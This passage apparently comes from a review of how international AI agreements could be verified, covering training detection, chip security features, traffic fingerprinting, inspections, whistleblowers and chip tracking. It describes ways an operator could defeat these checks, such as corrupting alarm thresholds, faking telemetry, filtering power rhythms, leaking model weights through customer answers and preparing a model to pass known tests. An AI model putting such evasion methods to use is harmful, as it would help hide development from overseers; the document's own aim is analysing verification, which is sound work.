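Kimpson also found that an operator could corrupt the sample of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 in the sample completely hid one kind of secret training. The system still caught ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

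Measurements that require less access are easier to defeat. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that chips already produce, with more than 1,400 records covering over 100 hours. This method needs no new hardware, but the operator controls the software that supplies the readings and could fake them. An inspector could instead watch the electricity meter for a whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as adding a regular rhythm to the power supply. In that model, filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around the rhythm hides it.

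### Security features inside the chips

A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved basic software. Baker and colleagues suggest that this software could record each job and sign a certificate naming the code, data and model that produced a result. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could then run an agreed test on an encrypted model. The inspector would not see the model, and the model's owner would not see the test questions.

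No outside sensor could give such exact information. Several companies sell or plan to sell chips with versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

The same features would have to withstand a government with full control of the chips, perhaps helped by their manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly broken weaker protections, and Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in its own and AMD's security technology in 2024. Many flaws in finished hardware cannot be repaired, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals rely on chip-based metering and proofs of compliance that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

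### Monitoring a data center's connections

Inspectors can judge whether a data center is suited to large-scale training by looking at how its chips are connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Connections within a group would be fast, but those leading out would be too slow for large-scale training, though fast enough to send text to customers. Inspectors would need to see the cables and watch for changes, but not see any code.

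Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that passes between a data center and the outside world. Their device would compute fingerprints of the traffic and send only those to the inspector, while the developer kept the original data. The inspector could later pick a fingerprint and require the developer to take the matching data to a secure site for checking. Passive splitters in the optical cables would let the developer confirm that only fingerprints reached the inspector. The two sides would not have to trust the same processor.

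Nobody had built the device when its designers described it in June 2026. They expected a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The design has a serious gap: a developer could hide information in a model's answers to customers. The designers estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Better methods for reproducing a model's answers exactly would reduce the leak. The device is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the data center, not to prevent the work itself.

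### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Governments could begin inspections without waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras immediately. They judge most of the other methods they studied to be years from ready, but think more physical access can often replace the missing technology. Relying on that access could make an early agreement possible, but it would also mean accepting more of the risk that Coe and Vaynman describe.

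Inspectors could also interview employees separately, asking only agreed questions, and look for contradictions. An employee can say whether a data center ran an undeclared job without explaining a training method.

A whistleblower program would make it easier for employees to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest showing staff some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they can spot false ones. Employees would regularly meet inspectors in person, because a government could otherwise stop them from making contact. The program could also offer anonymity and rewards, and accept only reports of violations so that it did not become a way to leak trade secrets.

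The more people know about a violation, the more likely someone is to report it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 92 percent. With five people, it is 23 percent. A careful government would choose those five for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, but a secret project could need fewer people as AI does more of the work. China's reported travel limits on AI staff and some of their families would also give potential whistleblowers there good reason to stay silent.

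### Data centers that nobody declared

Even perfect inspections of every declared site would not reveal a secret one. Satellites and power records might help, but a government could put a data center underground or divide the work among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking the chips, beginning at the few factories that make them. Inspectors would follow new chips from production to destruction and check random samples along the way.

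The chips already in use are the main weakness. Even if governments could find 98.5 percent of them, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the rest could be enough for a large secret project. Intelligence agencies, or whistleblowers at construction firms and suppliers, might reveal some of those remaining chips.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection only has to be likely enough to deter cheating. That favors an agreement while dangerous models still need very large clusters. As algorithms improve, such models need fewer chips, so the same number of missing chips matters more.

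### Hardware that neither side trusts

The United States and China would each suspect monitoring equipment made in the other country. Baker and colleagues recommend putting the monitoring in separate, simple devices whose designs both countries have examined. Each country could take apart a random sample to check that the devices match the designs. Checking these devices is much easier than checking every part of an advanced AI chip, though millions of chips might need sensors.

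Training is harder to re-run independently of the host's hardware, because exact results may depend on the type of chip. A chip of the host's type might contain a hidden flaw that makes false results look true. Imitating the host's chips on other hardware could take about 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed, which limits this method to very small checks.

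### Inspection as cover for spying

Iraq's experience shows that a host can have good reason to fear inspectors even when it has no banned weapons. An inspector at an AI facility might recruit staff, plant a device, or identify where an attack would do the most damage. Baker and colleagues reply that hosts can accompany inspectors everywhere and limit what they take away, as in nuclear inspections. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the risk of attack.

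Inspectors from a neutral agency may be no safer than a rival's, since the CIA infiltrated United Nations teams in Iraq. Technical monitoring also has risks. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of AI models, so raw recordings of these signals should not leave the site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that others could misuse verification tools and that published research on them could help cheaters.

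Even pass-or-fail answers can reveal a secret if an inspector may ask enough questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among about a million possibilities. The two sides can agree on the tests in advance and limit their number, but a host that knows every test can prepare a model or a false record to pass them. Baker and colleagues suggest making some tests public and keeping others secret. The host would then have to let the inspector's secret test run on its most valuable model, trusting the limit on the test's output to protect its secrets.
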